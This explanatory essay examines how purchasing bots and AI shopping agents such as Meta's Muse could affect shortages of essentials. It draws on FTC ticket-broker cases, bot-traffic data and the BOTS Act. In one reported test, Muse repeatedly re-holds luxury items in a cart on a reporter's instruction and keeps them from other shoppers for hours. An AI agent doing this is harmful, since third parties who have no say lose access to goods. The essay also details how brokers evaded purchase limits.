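# Autonomous Purchasing Agents and Shortages of Essential Goods

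## Shortages, resale profit and software that buys

A purchasing agent is software that finds, reserves or buys goods for someone with little or no human action per purchase. The simplest are scripts, short programs that resellers have used for years to buy up tickets and sneakers moments after a sale opens. The newest are AI shoppers, which run on a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots), take instructions in plain words and use a shop's website much as a person would. The worry is that, in a shortage, infant formula or antibiotics could sell out as big concerts do, before most people have loaded the page, and then reappear elsewhere at twice the price.

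Nearly all the experience so far comes from luxuries. Price is a good place to start in working out which parts of it would apply to food, fuel and medicine.

### Below the market-clearing price

The market-clearing price of a good is the price at which the quantity buyers want equals the quantity on sale. Sellers frequently charge less. A band may want ordinary fans in the hall, a supermarket may worry about what customers will remember after an emergency, a state may forbid the increase, and often nobody at head office has noticed that demand has jumped. More people then want the good at its price than can have it, so the seller has to ration it, meaning that something other than price determines who gets it. A shop that leaves the product page up until the stock runs out is also rationing, by first come, first served, which gives the item to whoever completes the order earliest.

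Suppose a shop has 1,000 units of a product priced at $20, and 3,000 people want one each at that price. Excess demand (the gap between what buyers want and what is on sale) is 2,000 units, so 2,000 people will get nothing, however the shop allocates its stock. Suppose also that the market-clearing price is $35, the price at which only 1,000 of the 3,000 would still buy. Anyone who gets a unit at $20 can then resell it for about $35 and keep $15. Buying scarce goods below the market-clearing price to resell them for more is called scalping. The potential profit on the whole stock is 1,000 × ($35 − $20) = $15,000. Marketplace fees and unsold units would reduce this, but scalpers are competing for roughly that amount.

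In a physical queue, everyone has to give up time to buy. Someone who values an hour at $15 will wait up to an hour to make $15, and nobody can stand in two places. Online, the queue lasts only the seconds between the release and the last order, and a program can make extra attempts at almost no cost. A person with a phone gets one try, with odds of one in three if everyone is equally quick. A reseller who pays $600 for a script earns that back on the fortieth unit and can run the script again at the next release. Resellers therefore spend money on faster software and more accounts, in principle until their combined spending approaches the $15,000 total resale profit, without adding to the 1,000 units on sale.

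Resale still has a reasonable defense. If the shop drew its 1,000 winners at random from the 3,000, only about 333 units would go to people willing to pay $35 or more, and the other 667 would go to people unwilling to pay that much. After scalping, nearly all the units end up with the people who value them most in dollars. That is a decent argument for concert tickets, even if the band and the fans resent the reseller keeping the difference, but it works only when dollars are a fair measure of need.

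### What makes a good essential

An essential good is one whose lack causes serious harm and which has no close substitute in the short run, such as staple food, fuel, medicine or infant formula. A driver can switch from petrol to an electric car over a few years, but has no replacement for petrol within days. Some goods are essential only to certain households, as formula is to those with a young baby who isn't breastfed. Supply is also slow to increase, because a plant that makes formula or sterile injections needs equipment, ingredients and a regulator's approval. A high price therefore adds very little supply in the same week.

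All of this makes demand inelastic, which means that people hardly cut their purchases when the price goes up. Suppose two goods each normally sell 1,000 units at $20, and each loses a tenth of its supply. For the first, a 1% price rise cuts purchases by 1%, and the market-clearing price rises to about $22. For the second, a 1% price rise cuts purchases by only 0.1%, and the market-clearing price rises to about $57. If shops keep both prices at $20, resellers could make about $2,000 on the remaining 900 units of the first good and about $33,600 on the remaining 900 units of the second. The elasticities are made up, but resellers do stand to make more from a shortage when people need the good more.

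Some factors, however, discourage the resale of essential goods. Resellers can't freely buy prescription drugs, infant formula expires, and people who would tolerate a marked-up sneaker may report a marked-up antibiotic. Resale of essentials is therefore rarer than the potential profit alone would suggest, which is one reason most of the evidence concerns luxuries.

The harms differ in kind as well as in size. Money could probably make up for a missed concert, but a refund does not help a person with type 1 diabetes who runs out of insulin and can be in hospital within days. The defence of scalping fails for essential goods because a parent with $25 in the bank loses to a bidder with $57, however hungry the baby is.

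### Scripts, reorders and AI shoppers

A purchasing agent's effect on a shortage depends more on its principal, the person or firm it acts for, than on how capable the software is.

A reseller's script typically monitors one product page, fills in the order form from stored details and submits it as soon as stock appears. A household's purchases are limited by what it can use, such as how much formula one baby drinks. The reseller has no use for the goods, so this limit doesn't apply, and the script can keep ordering as long as the resale price stays above the shop price and the shop accepts the orders.

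Automatic reorders include nappy subscriptions that deliver every four weeks, pharmacy refills and printers that order their own ink. The quantity matches what the household uses, and the orders do not race other buyers for stock. But they go out on schedule even during a shortage, and the person who set them up may have forgotten about them.

An AI shopper has features of both. It usually buys for a household that will use the goods, as with a reorder, but it can follow an open-ended instruction such as "get this the moment it's back in stock", which until recently took a script and someone able to write one. Resellers can give it the same instruction. Because many households may rely on the same few models, their agents could also respond to the same news in similar ways and at nearly the same time, more reliably than separate shoppers with different habits would.

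### From instruction to payment: Meta's Muse

AI shoppers that actually pay are recent. At an industry panel in June 2026, the technology consultant Matt Maher said that customers could not easily get an AI agent to complete a purchase, and blamed security protocols, missing standards and retailers' own policies, as Kahn (2026), in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*, reported. OpenAI had by then moved away from Instant Checkout, its feature for buying inside ChatGPT. Three months later Meta released Muse, a general-purpose personal agent for US users with a free tier. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) and the payments company Stripe, a purchase goes like this:

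1. The user writes to Muse as if texting a person, in its own app or in WhatsApp, and says what to buy.
2. Muse opens a browser on a virtual machine, a private computer simulated in Meta's cloud. There it searches shops and fills in forms, and it carries on after the user closes the app.
3. Whatever Muse tries to send to the internet goes first through Sentinel, a second agent that runs on the same machine but apart from Muse. Sentinel can allow the action, block it or refer it to the user.
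4. At checkout Muse comes back to the chat with the total, and the user approves it or doesn't.
5. Link, Stripe's digital wallet, pays. At more than a million businesses that accept Link, it uses the payment method the user has saved there. For any other shop, Link issues a single-use virtual card that covers only the approved purchase. Muse never sees the underlying card details.

Meta has since added a second way to pay, through the e-commerce platform Shopify, while Amazon blocks Muse from its site altogether (Albu, 2026, *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*).

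For scarce goods, the fourth step matters most. Software can find a restocked item in the middle of the night, but if it has to wait for a sleeping person to tap "approve", a reseller's script that needs no approval will buy the item first. (Goods may also sit in a cart in the meantime, as the next section discusses.) When Muse reached the UK in November 2026, Meta said that each purchase needs its own approval, even if the shopper has already connected the store and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026).

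This may not last. Meta's executives worry that people who must approve every small action end up approving by reflex, and they designed Muse to let lower-risk tasks proceed once the user has authorized them, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. Purchases currently count as sensitive. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes OpenAI's Wallet, released in November 2026, which lets agents pay within limits the customer sets. A standing limit of that kind could remove the delay, and a household trying hard to get a medicine that keeps selling out would want one.

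Current agents are also not very good at shopping. Visa had 22 of them shop for a TV, a laptop and a hair appliance, 15 trips each, and Wahba reported that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Some agents misread what the shopper wanted and some didn't know what to ask. Buying a known brand of formula is easier than choosing a television, so agents may well fail less often with essentials, but Visa didn't test that.

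### How many people let AI pay

Far more people use AI to choose products than to buy them. In February 2026, Envision Horizons surveyed 1,035 US adults and found that 63.1% had used AI for product research, up from 49% a year earlier (EMARKETER, *AI is quietly deciding which products consumers never see*). More than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to help them choose (Manic, 2026, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*).

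Willingness to let AI handle payment is much lower and varies with the wording of the question. Visa (2026) found that 23% of US consumers trust generative AI to handle payments for them. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) cites a *Vogue Business* survey in which 31% would outsource shopping to an agent but 72% would not share card details. Practical Ecommerce reported that the marketing firm Omnisend found only 8.29% of its US respondents fully comfortable with AI completing a transaction, and that 27% of Gen Z respondents to an Ipsos poll would let an agent choose and buy without approval. The Ipsos question is the most relevant to shortages because buying without approval removes the human delay. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) cites a Channel V Media survey of 7,675 people, which found that 8% of US adults already use agentic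 AI of any kind, for shopping or anything else.

Counts of actual orders are better evidence than polls if they separate the orders that agents place from other sales involving AI. The fraud-prevention company Forter, which tracks orders across its network of merchants, distinguishes shoppers who click through from a chatbot, sales in which AI played some part, and orders that an agent itself placed. Only the last group competes for stock at machine speed. According to Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), agent-placed orders were 197 times their 2025 peak-season level between November 26 and 30, 2026. In the week to November 29, Muse placed 53% of these orders, xAI's Grok 19% and ChatGPT 18%.

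For the same Black Friday, Shopify reported only a 3.3-fold increase in sales by AI shopping agents (Ehsan, 2026, *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More*). The two companies are probably counting different things or starting from very different bases. Ehsan pointed out that nobody had put a dollar figure on these sales, and without one neither multiple means much.

Agents made less than 1% of US Black Friday and Cyber Monday purchases, according to Ndidi Oteh, who runs Accenture's marketing arm, Accenture Song (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*). Manic's figure was about one order in 6,150, or 0.016%, which is about one-sixtieth of Oteh's upper limit. Far more people use the products than buy through them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that over 10 million people had used Muse, Fortune (2026) reported.

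In the shop with 1,000 units and 3,000 would-be buyers, Manic's figure of one in 6,150 means that, on average, about 0.5 buyers would have an AI shopper. Household agents would then make no difference to who gets the goods, though a single reseller's script still could. Oteh thinks the agents' share could reach 10% next year. That would be about a 600-fold rise from Manic's figure, which seems less absurd given that Forter has just recorded a 197-fold one. At 10%, 300 buyers would have AI shoppers, and if the software got all of them to the front of the line, they would take 30% of the stock.

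Those figures come from a holiday weekend, though, when people mostly buy discounted things they want rather than need. Forter sorts agents' orders into travel, physical goods, digital goods and food delivery, without separate categories for groceries or medicine. Households may let agents buy weekly staples sooner than gifts, because repeat purchases need less judgment, or later, because mistakes do more harm, and the 2026 figures don't show which is more likely.

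## Bots that buy first or hold stock without buying

Retailers call any program that visits websites automatically a bot, including those that search engines use to index pages, price-comparison sites use to collect prices, and resellers use to buy things. In a first-come, first-served sale, a reseller's bot goes through the same steps as any customer, but it checks the page far more often and takes only seconds to order and pay. Walmart (2020) warned that a successful bot can complete many transactions before a person completes one.

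### Watching for stock

Checking more often helps most when nobody knows when the goods will come back. Suppose a shop restocks infant formula without notice and sells out in five minutes. A parent who loads the page once an hour has a one-in-twelve chance of looking during those five minutes, and otherwise misses the sale however fast they can type. A program that checks every 6.5 seconds (a real rate, from the memory-chip case below) finds the stock after about three seconds on average.

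At an announced sale, buyers are already on the page, so bots' only advantage is completing the form and payment faster. A person with a saved address and card might need half a minute, which is too slow if bots clear the stock in ten seconds but fast enough if it lasts five minutes. Sneaker and console launches mostly had a published start time, whereas formula and medicine are mostly restocked when a delivery arrives, so I expect monitoring for restocks to matter more for essentials.

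Checking for availability is also the easiest part of a bot's work to share. In early 2021 the software engineer Huge Ma built TurboVax, which checked New York's vaccine-booking sites and posted open appointments publicly on Twitter. Such alerts don't take appointments from anyone, but they favor people who can book immediately.

An agent that watches for stock on one buyer's behalf reduces other buyers' chances. In the earlier example of a shop with 1,000 units and 3,000 would-be buyers, everyone starts with a one-in-three chance. If 300 of them have agents that always get there first, the other 2,700 compete for 700 units and their chance falls to 26%. If 1,000 have such agents, nobody else gets anything. If all 3,000 do, everyone's chance returns to one in three, but they now need the software to have that chance.

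### Sneakers, consoles and graphics cards

Resellers got early practice with bots by buying sneakers. Around 2012 Nike reserved pairs of some limited shoes for the people who replied first on Twitter, and fans soon ran scripts that replied almost instantly. By the end of the decade resellers could buy or rent ready-made sneaker bots, so they no longer had to know how to program.

During the pandemic, bots also targeted game consoles. When Walmart held a PlayStation 5 sale on November 25, 2020, a filter added a few hours earlier blocked more than 20 million bot attempts in the first 30 minutes, or about 11,000 a second. One program can make thousands of attempts, so this count is a poor guide to the number of resellers. It also excludes any bots that the filter mistook for customers. Walmart said that it checked orders afterwards and cancelled those placed by bots, and that real customers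 bought the vast majority of its new consoles. The company had a clear interest in saying this, but it also had order records that outsiders lacked.

NVIDIA's launch of its RTX 3080 graphics card two months earlier, in September 2020, had gone worse. The cards sold out almost at once, and NVIDIA wrote afterwards that it had never seen bots "at this scale and sophistication". It had planned to send an email at 6:00 a.m., as the sale opened, to people who had asked for an alert. Errors on its site delayed the emails until later that morning. People whose software was watching the page did not need the emails, but most recipients read theirs after the cards were gone.

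NVIDIA cancelled "hundreds" of bot orders for the RTX 3080 before they shipped, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Posts RTX 3080 FAQ*. PC Invasion (2020) counted more than 700 of the cards for sale on eBay. Neither number is enough to work out the bots' share without knowing how many cards were sold, and some of the eBay sellers may have been ordinary buyers who managed to get a card and then decided not to keep it.

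The retailer Newegg sold the same card with bot protection switched on. It had more traffic than on the morning of Black Friday and ran out in five minutes. "Orders were human," it wrote. Newegg could not have counted the bots it missed, but a shop with that many visitors and so few cards can sell out without bots. Bots change who goes without and how much some of those people then pay a reseller.

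### Memory chips: visits and units

The 2026 shortage of DDR5, the current generation of computer memory, is closer to an essential-goods shortage in one respect, because the shortfall began well before the memory reached shops. Data centers are on track to take about 70% of the world's memory-chip output this year, TechSpot reported, and new factories take years to build. Shop prices rose accordingly. Tom's Hardware's *DDR5 scalper bots now outnumber shoppers 10 to 1* tracked 128-gigabyte kits, the cheapest of which cost $3,399 in August, ten times its record low.

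Scalpers still charged more than those prices. TechSpot reported that some configurations sold for well over $2,000 after several markups on top of the earlier price increases.

The best-known evidence of bots in this market comes from DataDome, a company that sells protection against them. DataDome's *Scarcity in DDR5 RAM Fueled by AI Demand Sparks Massive Scalping Surge* (2026) reported that bad bots made almost six times as many visits as legitimate traffic to DDR5 product pages across a few shopping sites. The company also examined one operation from which it had blocked more than 10 million requests. In a sample hour, the operation sent about 50,000 requests to 91 product listings, or 551 per listing, which is one every 6.5 seconds. The traffic did not drop at weekends, when shops normally lose 20–40% of their visitors, which is a good reason to think it was automated.

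In August Jérôme Segura, DataDome's head of threat research, posted a higher figure of about ten automated requests for each legitimate visit to one retailer's DDR5 pages, with bad bots making up 91% of the traffic. APH Networks' *RAM buyers are competing with bots nearly 10 to 1* (2026) described the data as two weeks of blocked traffic. Tom's Hardware objected that DataDome had not published a sample window or method, or named the retailer. The rise from six to ten may therefore be a difference between shops rather than a change over time.

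BGR's *Researchers Claim That Scalper Bots Are Taking Over 90% Of Traffic* (2026) misread counts of visits as counts of people, reporting that bots outnumbered "legitimate" customers. Even the legitimate visits in the March ratio included harmless bots, as SiliconANGLE's *AI memory gold rush sparks high-speed bot assault on DDR5 inventory* (2026) noted.

A bot's share of a page's traffic does not show how much it buys. A program that checks a page every 6.5 seconds makes about 13,300 requests a day. If the page also gets 1,300 genuine visits that day, the program accounts for 91% of the traffic, yet it might buy every unit, one unit or none. The operation that DataDome studied made one request per session and never used the cart or the search box. A second program may have placed the orders, but DataDome gave no count of units bought.

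DataDome nevertheless concluded that bots were buying up the stock and driving prices higher. The bots may well have been buying, since few people would check 91 listings every few seconds out of curiosity, and the goods could be resold at a profit. But the traffic came through the infrastructure of an online service, and a service that sends restock alerts to ordinary shoppers would produce much the same pattern. As households get AI shoppers that can monitor a page, bot traffic will rise even if resellers buy no more than before. Finding out who got the goods would require order records showing how many units went to one address or card, and data on how many units appeared on resale sites.

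BGR also complained that scalpers leave memory unused, whereas data centers at least use theirs. How much this hurts depends on how long resale takes. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 units a week, resellers buy 300 of them, and each unit takes two weeks to find a buyer. Households get 700 units in each of the first two weeks. From the third week on, the resellers release 300 units as they buy another 300, so households get 1,000 again, some at a markup. The bots have taken 600 units out of use at the start of the shortage, though they have not permanently reduced the weekly supply. Someone building a computer can wait two weeks, but a household that is out of formula can't.

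### Holding an item without paying for it

Resellers must pay for goods to buy them first, but they can sometimes hold goods without paying anything. On some sites, an item in a customer's cart is reserved until the customer pays, removes it or runs out of time. Sites do this so that slow shoppers don't lose the item while typing in a card number.

Many ordinary shops don't reserve items in online carts, so a tub of formula in one shopper's cart often stays on sale to others until someone checks out. Temporary holds are more common when each item is unique or tied to a time, such as a secondhand handbag, a theater seat or a doctor's appointment.

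A free hold can let a reseller profit from items that would lose money on average if bought first. If a $20 item has a 40% chance of reselling at $35 and can't be returned, buying it first loses $6 on average, because 0.4 × $35 is only $14. A reseller who holds the item, advertises it and pays only once a buyer appears makes 0.4 × $15, or $6 on average, and loses nothing if no buyer comes. Nobody else can buy the item during the hold. Security engineers call this denial of inventory when it is done on a large scale, and a competitor or prankster could do it without intending to buy anything.

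An AI shopper could have a similar effect by accident. Meta designed Muse to ask its user before it pays, and some shops will hold the item while the agent waits for an answer. If 300 of the 3,000 buyers have agents that do this, and 100 of those users are asleep, 100 of the 1,000 units are off sale until the holds end. If the units come back after 20 minutes, this is a minor nuisance. If the agents keep putting them back in the cart to avoid losing them, they stay off sale until morning.

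### The Muse test on The RealReal

The RealReal sells secondhand luxury goods and has only one of each item. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that shoppers may hold an item in the cart for 20 minutes, and that the company can't allow indefinite holds because it wants everyone to have a chance to buy. In October 2026, a reporter showed that an AI shopper would renew a hold.

Mia Sato of The Verge told Meta's AI agent Muse to put the ten newest listings from a favorite brand on The RealReal into a cart, and to add them again whenever a hold expired. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Repeatedly Put The RealReal Listings Back in a Cart* (2026) reported that the items stayed unavailable to other shoppers for hours. Sato never meant to buy them and ended the test without a purchase. Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* (2026) pointed out that Muse was following deliberate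 instructions, and that the test did not show that any customer gave up on a purchase or lost money.

The two accounts differ on how the holds were renewed. Radar Digital reported that Sato gave a standing instruction to repeat the step, while EconoTimes wrote that Sato repeated the request after each hold ran out. If Sato had to ask again every 20 minutes, the holds still depended on a person, and the test is less alarming than it sounds.

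If each hold lasts 20 minutes and the next begins a minute later, an item is blocked for 20 of every 21 minutes, or about 95% of the time. The one-minute gap is an assumption, since the reports describe the gaps only as brief. Someone who checks ten times at scattered moments has about a 39% chance of finding the item available at least once. A program that checks every 6.5 seconds will check about nine times during each gap and will nearly always find the item available. Repeated holds therefore block people much more effectively than they block other bots.

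A person could do all this by hand, but keeping ten items blocked for eight hours takes about 23 rounds, or some 230 additions to the cart, and few people would do that for a handbag they don't want. An agent can do it after a sentence or two of instructions.

Shortening the hold has limited effect. A five-minute hold with a one-minute gap between holds still blocks an item 83% of the time, and it also expires before some slow but honest shoppers can finish buying. Making an account wait an hour before it can hold the same item again would cut the blocked time to 25%, unless the holder has several accounts.

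Meta's approval step did not apply here because there was no purchase to approve. A hold costs the user nothing, so a rule that protects the user's money does not prevent it. But the hold keeps stock from other shoppers, who have no say in what Muse does.

*Online Shopping Platforms Turn Against Third-Party AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that The RealReal responded by making it harder for AI agents to log in, add items to carts and check out. Three days earlier, Radar Digital had reported a milder position from the company's chief technology officer, Luke Friang, who said that outside agents could still browse, use accounts and interact with the marketplace, and that the company had protections against harmful automation. The company may have hardened its position between the two reports, or it may mean to slow agents down without banning them.

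One reporter did this deliberately on one site. It is good evidence that a current AI shopper will hold stock for hours when its user asks, but it doesn't show that many users ask.

### Delivery slots, appointments and medicine

Grocery delivery is the essential service most like The RealReal's cart, because some supermarkets reserve a delivery slot for an hour or more while the customer fills a basket. The number of vans limits the number of slots. In spring 2020, when many people were afraid to enter shops, slots in large cities sold out for days ahead. Programmers wrote scripts that watched Amazon Fresh and Whole Foods for open slots, and some shared the scripts online.

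As far as anyone could tell, most people who used bots to book grocery delivery slots wanted food for their own households rather than for resale, but they still took slots from others. Supermarkets released new slots at odd hours, as vans became available or customers cancelled, so the slots went to people who could write a program to watch for them or knew someone who could. The old and the ill, who had the most reason to stay at home, were not especially likely to be among them. An AI shopper that takes instructions in plain words would remove the need to program, but that would make access fairer only among people who have an AI shopper.

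Holding a delivery slot does more damage than holding a handbag, because the handbag can still be sold when the hold ends, but a slot expires. Suppose an agent reserves three slots so that its user can choose one in the evening. The other two go back on sale, but if that happens an hour before the van leaves, few households will have an order ready, and the van may go out partly empty. The supermarket then delivers less food than it could have, in a week when it is turning customers away. Clinic and vaccine appointments can also go unused this way, and in some places people have resold them.

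Medicines can also be held without being bought, usually for longer than items in an online cart. When a US pharmacy fills a prescription, it commonly sets the package aside for a week or two before returning it to the shelf if the patient doesn't collect it. During a shortage, this keeps the medicine from other patients. This happens without bots, but an agent that requests refills on time for a user who forgets to collect them would make it worse. The need for a prescription keeps most resellers out.

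Formula and over-the-counter medicines lack that safeguard. Bots that buy first are a greater threat to them than bots that hold stock, because ordinary shops often leave goods on sale until checkout, and a reseller needs only a resale price high enough to make the effort worthwhile. Petrol is hardly exposed to either. A filling station has no online cart, and drivers have to bring the car, so in a fuel shortage they compete by queueing.

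## Ticket brokers, purchase limits and the BOTS Act

Nobody outside the shops knows how many memory chips bots bought in 2026. Concert ticket purchases are better documented because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, has investigated several ticket brokers, which buy from the official seller to resell at a higher price. It has told courts how many tickets each broker bought, through how many accounts and often at what profit. The FTC has settled with four brokers since 2021 and is suing two more. None of these cases has gone to trial, so the figures below are the government's allegations.

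### How one broker looks like many customers

Ticketmaster handles the first sale of tickets for at least 80% of major US concert venues, according to the FTC. For popular events it caps how many tickets a customer may buy, often at four to eight. The quantity menu on its site stops at the cap. To catch customers who exceed it by ordering again, Ticketmaster also checks whether orders share a name, billing address, account, card number or IP address (the number that identifies a connection to the internet). Sometimes it texts a code to the phone on the account.

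The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) against Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, describes how the company allegedly got past each check:

1. It made, bought or otherwise obtained more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts in a little over three years, many of them in invented names. Flyers in Baltimore offered strangers $5 to open an account and hand over the password, and another $5 to $20 whenever the account received a code for a presale.
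2. It paid with thousands of card numbers, including virtual ones.
3. It routed orders through proxy services, which pass traffic through other computers, so the orders seemed to come from many places.
4. It collected the texted codes with SIM banks, devices that each hold dozens of phone SIM cards.

Elite Events, a Georgia broker that also traded as Smart Scalpers, relied more on people. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), it recruited hundreds of "pullers", many of them in Egypt or the Philippines, and told them by email and group chat which shows to buy. Its job advertisements promised $400 to $600 for a good week of 80 to 120 tickets, or about $5 a ticket. One puller opened 28 accounts, and the firm kept the passwords. The pullers used browsers that run many separate sessions at once, each with its own proxy, so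 one person could hold several places in the same online queue. A tip sheet suggested moving the periods around in a Gmail address, because Gmail ignores them but a ticket site may treat each version as a different address.

In November 2024 the company's operations chief emailed more than 50 of these workers about a Tate McRae concert, telling them to "buy all we can" and to use a new account, card and email address if they had already bought tickets.

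People therefore did much of this buying, using software to disguise it. Key Investment Group denies using bots. But a puller's job was to wait for an instruction in a chat, log in, pick seats and pay, which is roughly what an AI shopper does. New pullers also had to get approval before they paid, as Meta's Muse does. If software can do the same work for much less than $5 a ticket, brokers could afford to buy tickets, or other goods, with thinner resale margins.

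### The broker cases

The first BOTS Act cases came in 2021, when three New York brokers (Cartisim, Just In Time Tickets and Concert Specials) settled. The FTC alleged that they had used hundreds of fictitious accounts and software that automatically searched for and reserved seats to buy more than 150,000 tickets. These methods are the closest match to the sneaker bots. According to the Justice Department, the defendants in at least one of the cases had earlier promised not to use ticket bots. The court entered judgments totaling more than $31 million, but the brokers could not pay that much and had to pay only $3.7 million, or about $25 a ticket.

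The FTC sued Key Investment Group in August 2025, and the case is still open. The complaint alleges that the company bought at least 379,776 tickets in 14 months, through some 107,000 separate purchases, for nearly $57 million, and resold a portion of them for about $64 million. For concerts and other non-sports events, over a slightly different period, the complaint lists $46.8 million in purchases and $52.4 million in resales. That is a markup of 12%, before the cost of staff and the company's 13,000 accounts.

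Elite Events settled in July 2026. The FTC alleged that it had exceeded the ticket limit at more than 2,400 events, buying about 87,000 tickets and making more than $3.5 million in profit. The proposed order sets a penalty of $10.7 million but suspends the rest once the company and its owners have paid $300,000, less than a tenth of the alleged profit. The FTC said this was again because they can't afford more. The order also forbids them to buy tickets with a card or wallet in anyone else's name. That may hurt them more than the payment, since the business depended on using other people's names.

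REPS & Co., a San Diego broker, is by far the largest. According to Giacomazzo's *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert* (2026), the Justice Department and the FTC sued it on October 15, 2026, alleging that it had spent more than $1.3 billion on over 18.5 million tickets since 2022 and made at least $120.8 million. On those figures, it made about $6.50 a ticket. The company allegedly kept an "Error Bible", a guide for workers who ran into Ticketmaster's blocks. Two days after the filing, it had not responded publicly, according to WSOC-TV's *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes* (2026).

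Ticketmaster knew by 2018 how large REPS was. A slide the company prepared that year, which the FTC reproduced in its case against Key Investment Group, listed REPS as holding 1,074 accounts and about 103,000 concert tickets.

### Within the limit, many times over

The complaints give enough detail to work out how many tickets the average account bought.

| Concert | Broker | Tickets | Accounts | Average per account | Posted limit |
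|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift, Las Vegas, 2023 | Key Investment Group | 273 | 49 | 5.6 | 6 |
| Bruce Springsteen, New Jersey, 2023 | Key Investment Group | 1,530 | 277 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Beyoncé, Kansas City, 2023 | REPS | 7,624 | about 1,300 | 5.9 | 4 to 8 |
| Benson Boone, Arkansas, 2024 | Elite Events | 327 | 55 | 5.9 | 6 |
| Megan Moroney, Arkansas, 2025 | Elite Events | 242 | 223 | 1.1 | 4 to 6 |
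| Metallica, Virginia, 2025 | Elite Events | 277 | over 75 | under 3.7 | 2, 4 or 6, by sale stage |

Elite bought 327 Benson Boone tickets through 55 accounts, which could have bought 330 without any account passing the limit of six. At the Megan Moroney concert, most accounts can't have bought more than one or two. An average can hide a few accounts that went over, and some of the Metallica accounts may have broken the limit of two in the student presale. Still, a shop that checked each account against the cap would have found little wrong with most of these orders, even though one broker had evaded the per-person limit and bought hundreds of seats.

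The Springsteen concert is the exception. At four tickets each, 277 accounts could have bought 1,108, so at least 422 tickets exceeded even the per-account cap. The complaint doesn't explain how the accounts got past it.

Ticketmaster's written policy required each account to belong to a unique individual, but its support staff seem not to have known this. In February 2024 Key Investment Group wrote to them under a false name, said it had bought 61 Bad Bunny tickets through several accounts against a limit of six, and offered to have the orders cancelled. The staff replied that the limit applied per account and that buying with different accounts and cards was "within the guidelines". Key Investment Group already knew that the FTC was investigating, so it may have been hoping for that answer, but the reply still reflects badly on Ticketmaster.

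The trick would pay for cheaper goods too. In the earlier example of a $20 product that resells for $35, a cap of two per account leaves a reseller $30 for each account, against the $5 that the Baltimore flyers offered for one. However, tickets arrive electronically, so a made-up address works, while a tub of formula has to be delivered somewhere. A shop can cap deliveries per address, which makes physical goods harder to collect under invented names, although friends' addresses still work. (Supermarkets' limits on staples face the same problem at the till.)

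### The Eras Tour sale

The most famous ticket sale failure was the presale for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour on November 15, 2022. Fans had to register in advance with Ticketmaster's Verified Fan program. About 3.5 million did, and roughly 1.5 million of them received presale codes. The site struggled that morning, but Ticketmaster still sold more than two million tickets, then cancelled the general sale because so few were left. Live Nation, Ticketmaster's parent, partly blamed bots. Its president, Joe Berchtold, told senators that the company had faced "three times the amount of bot traffic than we had ever experienced".

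Bots weren't needed to sell out the tickets, though they may well have helped break the site. If every person with a code had wanted just two tickets, demand would have been three million tickets.

Key Investment Group's share of the tour was also tiny. The FTC alleges that it bought 2,280 tickets to 38 of the shows, or 60 a night in stadiums that hold more than 50,000 people, paying an average of $327 and reselling at $861. These tickets made up less than 1% of the non-sports tickets in the FTC's accounting but about a fifth of the total margin on them. Brokers earn little on an ordinary concert but a great deal on the few with tickets sold far below the market-clearing price. Other brokers also bought Eras tickets, but there is no public count of those tickets.

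Some brokers take a large share of the tickets to a single event. The 7,624 Beyoncé tickets were about a tenth of Arrowhead Stadium's capacity, or more, since not every seat faces the stage. For a Pitbull concert near Syracuse, REPS allegedly used 700 accounts to buy 5,430 tickets, according to Stereogum's *DOJ Sues Scalper For Illegally Buying 18.5M Tickets* (2026). The amphitheater holds about 17,500 people, so REPS would have had tickets for nearly a third of its capacity. The profit was a little over $120,000, or about $22 a ticket.

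### What the BOTS Act forbids

All these cases rest on the Better Online Ticket Sales Act, or BOTS Act, which Congress passed in 2016. It makes two things unlawful.

The BOTS Act prohibits two acts. The first is to "circumvent a security measure, access control system, or other technological control or measure" that a ticket issuer uses online to enforce its posted purchase limits or rules for the order of purchase. The second is to sell a ticket obtained that way, if the seller took part in the circumvention, could have controlled it, or knew or should have known about it. The law covers concerts, plays, sports and similar public events in venues that hold more than 200 people. Fines can reach about $53,000 per violation, but only if the violator knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that the conduct was illegal.

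The word "bot" appears in the BOTS Act only in the acronym. In its *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Key Investment Group argued that Congress nevertheless meant to stop bots, that the company doesn't use any, and that Ticketmaster had known and approved of its methods since at least 2018. Judge George L. Russell III of the US District Court for the District of Maryland was not persuaded. His *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) held that the Act applies to "any person", regardless of how vigorously an issuer enforces its own rules. He drew some support from a brief by Senator Marsha Blackburn, who drafted the law, and Senator Ben Ray Luján. Whether Ticketmaster condoned the purchases is a question for later in the case.

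This ruling decided only whether the suit could proceed, and at that stage a judge assumes the facts the FTC alleges are true. The company has not been found liable. *BOTS Act Judge Reverses, Tosses Challenge To FTC Case* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the company had sued the FTC first, over the same reading of the law, and that another ruling in June dismissed that suit because the company can make the same arguments as a defendant.

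The BOTS Act would not apply to a reseller who used 1,300 accounts to buy infant formula. Members of Congress introduced versions of the Stopping Grinch Bots Act in 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2023 to extend the BOTS Act's prohibitions to products and services sold online, but none passed. Britain has a similar gap. Its 2018 regulations make it an offence to use software to exceed ticket limits for profit, and a 2021 bill covering game consoles and computer parts failed.

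The American bill would do more for formula and over-the-counter medicine than for the toys its name suggests. But a law on this model protects only shops that post a limit or purchasing rule and enforce it with a technical control. If a pharmacy site puts 300 boxes of children's painkiller on sale with no cap, a reseller could lawfully buy them all because there is no control to circumvent.

### Three AI shoppers under the Act

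The FTC's BOTS Act cases so far concern brokers, so how the Act applies to a household's AI shopper has to be inferred from the statute's text.

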